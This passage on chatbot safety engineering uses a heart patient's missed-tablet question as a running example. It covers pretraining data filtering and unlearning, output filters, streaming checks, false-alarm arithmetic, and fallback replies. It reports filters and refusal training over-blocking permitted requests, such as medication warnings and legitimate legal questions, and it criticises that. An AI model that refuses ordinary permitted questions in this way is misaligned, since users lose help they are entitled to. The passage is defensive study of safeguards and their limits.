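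Judging whether a forgotten fact has really come back also requires a retrained model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies systems that represent networks of facts, gives the retrained model the same further training as the unlearned one. If both then produce the fact, they may have inferred it from the new data.

Removing harmful text has a longer-lasting effect when it happens before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword list and a classifier to remove documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did not harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.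 But they could still use the same information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if a search tool had found it, so the corpus a system searches must be filtered too.

Two other methods make knowledge harder to restore than ordinary unlearning does, but they require extra computing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate knowledge of a subject in certain parameters during training, so that the developer can remove those parameters afterwards. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a new model learns to imitate a model that lacks the unwanted ability.

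Blocking and removing harmful text suits some subjects better than others. Most chatbots don't need detailed knowledge of biological threats, but a health chatbot has to know about missed tablets to warn patients against taking extra ones.

### Checking the finished reply

An output filter checks the reply itself, so it can catch harmful advice whether it came from a pool of stored replies, a leaflet or the model's training. The quickest filter to build is a rule that blocks any reply containing "take an extra tablet to catch up." A developer can add this rule in minutes, but it misses "double your next dose" and also blocks the warning "Do not take an extra tablet to catch up."

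Classifiers can recognize a wider range of wording. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, compared two ways to use them with BlenderBot, a generative chatbot from Facebook. In the first, a classifier checked the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either, the system instead sent a prepared reply that changed the subject.

In the second, the team used the classifier only to prepare the training data. Wherever it flagged a message or reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, then trained the chatbot on the result. The chatbot learned to change the subject on its own, so it needed no filter when talking to users. This saves computing power, and people who download the model can't just switch the safeguard off.

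The team tested the systems on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive, and human judges rated the replies. The last column shows how often each system changed the subject in ordinary conversations, where it usually had no reason to.

| System | Replies judged safe | Subject changed in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% | – |
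| Trained in, basic classifier | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained in, classifier with extra machine-labeled data | 78.3% | 0.5% |
| Filter, basic classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Filter, classifier with extra machine-labeled data | 83.9% | 0.3% |
| Filter, classifier trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same filter plus a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% |

The best filter beat the best system with safety trained into the model by 18.3 percentage points, but much of that gap comes from using a better classifier. The best classifiers also had an advantage because their training data came from the same kind of conversation as the test. With the same classifier, filtering still led by 11.6 points in one comparison and 5.6 in the other.

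Xu and colleagues also tried banning words as the chatbot wrote its replies, much as the Alexa Prize teams had filtered replies with word lists. A separate classifier flagged 10.0% of the original chatbot's replies to Reddit threads. With the bans, it flagged 9.1% or 7.9%, depending on the list. The chatbot could write offensive replies without using any of the banned words.

The tablet advice contains no offensive words either. The basic safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of messages from conversations on sensitive topics, including medical advice, while the topic classifier recognized about 71% of the messages about medical advice. But a topic classifier can't distinguish good medical advice from bad. Adding the topic classifier made 2.2% more of the replies safe in the provoked conversations, but the system also changed the subject 16 times as often in ordinary ones.

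Newer filters also have to work quickly because many assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it. If the filter checks only the finished reply, a patient may already have read harmful advice, such as to take an extra tablet. Holding the reply back until it is complete prevents this but makes every user wait.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that checks replies as they appear. Its developers tested it on 332 pairs of replies. In each pair, both replies answered the same message, but one became harmful partway through while the other stayed safe. During development, one adjustment to the filter raised the share of harmful replies it caught from 47.6% to 72.6%, but lowered its overall F1 score from 81.0 to 76.3. In one early version, 37.4% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of the reply. The filter was evidently reacting to the user's message,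 since the reply had barely begun.

### A million replies

False alarms matter because most replies are harmless. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- harmful replies blocked: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- harmless replies blocked: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

The filter misses 50 harmful replies, and only 8.7% of the replies it blocks are harmful.

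Real filters can do much worse. In one test in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable cases. At those rates, it would stop 850 of the 1,000 harmful replies and block 89,910 harmless ones. But its false-alarm rate depends heavily on the text. It flagged no harmless requests in the study by Nawal and colleagues, so the 9% rate can't be assumed to hold for everyday conversation.

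A second, slower check can clear many of the harmless replies flagged by mistake. If it clears 95% of the 9,990 false alarms, about 500 remain. But if it also clears 5% of the 950 harmful replies, about 48 more reach users, which nearly doubles the number missed. People could check the 10,940 flagged replies instead, but at 20 seconds each this would take about 61 hours, and few users would wait for an answer.

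### What users lose

The overall rate of false alarms can be low even when the rate for some users is high. If 25,000 of the harmless replies are about medication and the filter blocks 20% of them, 2.5% of the conversations would produce 5,000 false alarms, about half the total. One in five people with a question about their tablets would get no answer, and some of the blocked replies would be warnings not to take an extra tablet.

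Filters can also wrongly flag legal questions. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested filters that check the user's message on 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign websites is a crime. One model that had not been adapted to the task wrongly flagged 85 of them, and another flagged 215. These models seem to have flagged questions because they named an offense, which a person has to do when asking how to obey the law.

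A writer's dialect, as well as the subject, can affect whether a filter blocks a message. Xu and colleagues cite research that found common hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity. A filter trained on such data may block harmless messages in that dialect more often than equivalent messages in standard English.

Training a model to refuse can also cause over-blocking, as it did in the search agent that Zhan and colleagues made safer. A blocked user may rephrase the question until the system answers, or seek advice from a less careful source. The filter's log still records the original block as a success unless somebody reads the conversation.

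### When the fallback reply fails

After blocking a reply, the system has to say something else. Xu and colleagues considered two kinds of fallback. One began, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say," and thanked the user for sharing. The other asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggested a random topic from a list of 1,087.

They chose the change of subject for most of their experiments because people found it more engaging. When asked which chatbot they would rather talk to at length, only 40% of judges preferred the version trained to apologize over the original. The version trained to change the subject got 46%, not significantly different from an even split.

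This is a reasonable way to respond to an insult, but not to somebody in distress. Suppose the heart patient writes, "I've stopped taking my pills because I don't see the point in going on." If a filter flags the message, the system might suggest talking about Cheetos, one of the topics it picked in the tests. It would be changing the subject just after the patient said something that may have been hard to say. The apology is kinder, but it offers no help either. Xu and colleagues note that they did not focus on responses to people who express an intention to harm themselves.

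In one study on responding to abuse, changing the subject while using the person's name was the best way to stop further offensive remarks. But a person in distress who stops talking about it may be in more danger, so a developer who measured success the same way for replies to distress could choose the worst one.

A developer can write several fallbacks and have the system choose one based on why the filter blocked the reply. For a question about a missed tablet, the system could refer the patient to a pharmacist or doctor. For a message that suggests suicide, it could acknowledge what the person said, give the number of a local crisis line and, if staff are available, offer to connect them to a person. This requires a classifier that can distinguish distress from abuse, which may involve the same words. When the classification is uncertain, offering help to someone who was joking does less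 damage than changing the subject when someone is in distress.

A fallback, like any stored reply, can be wrong for a particular conversation even if somebody approved it before release. Developers therefore need to read transcripts, as Tessa's designers did, starting with conversations in which the user stopped writing after a fallback.
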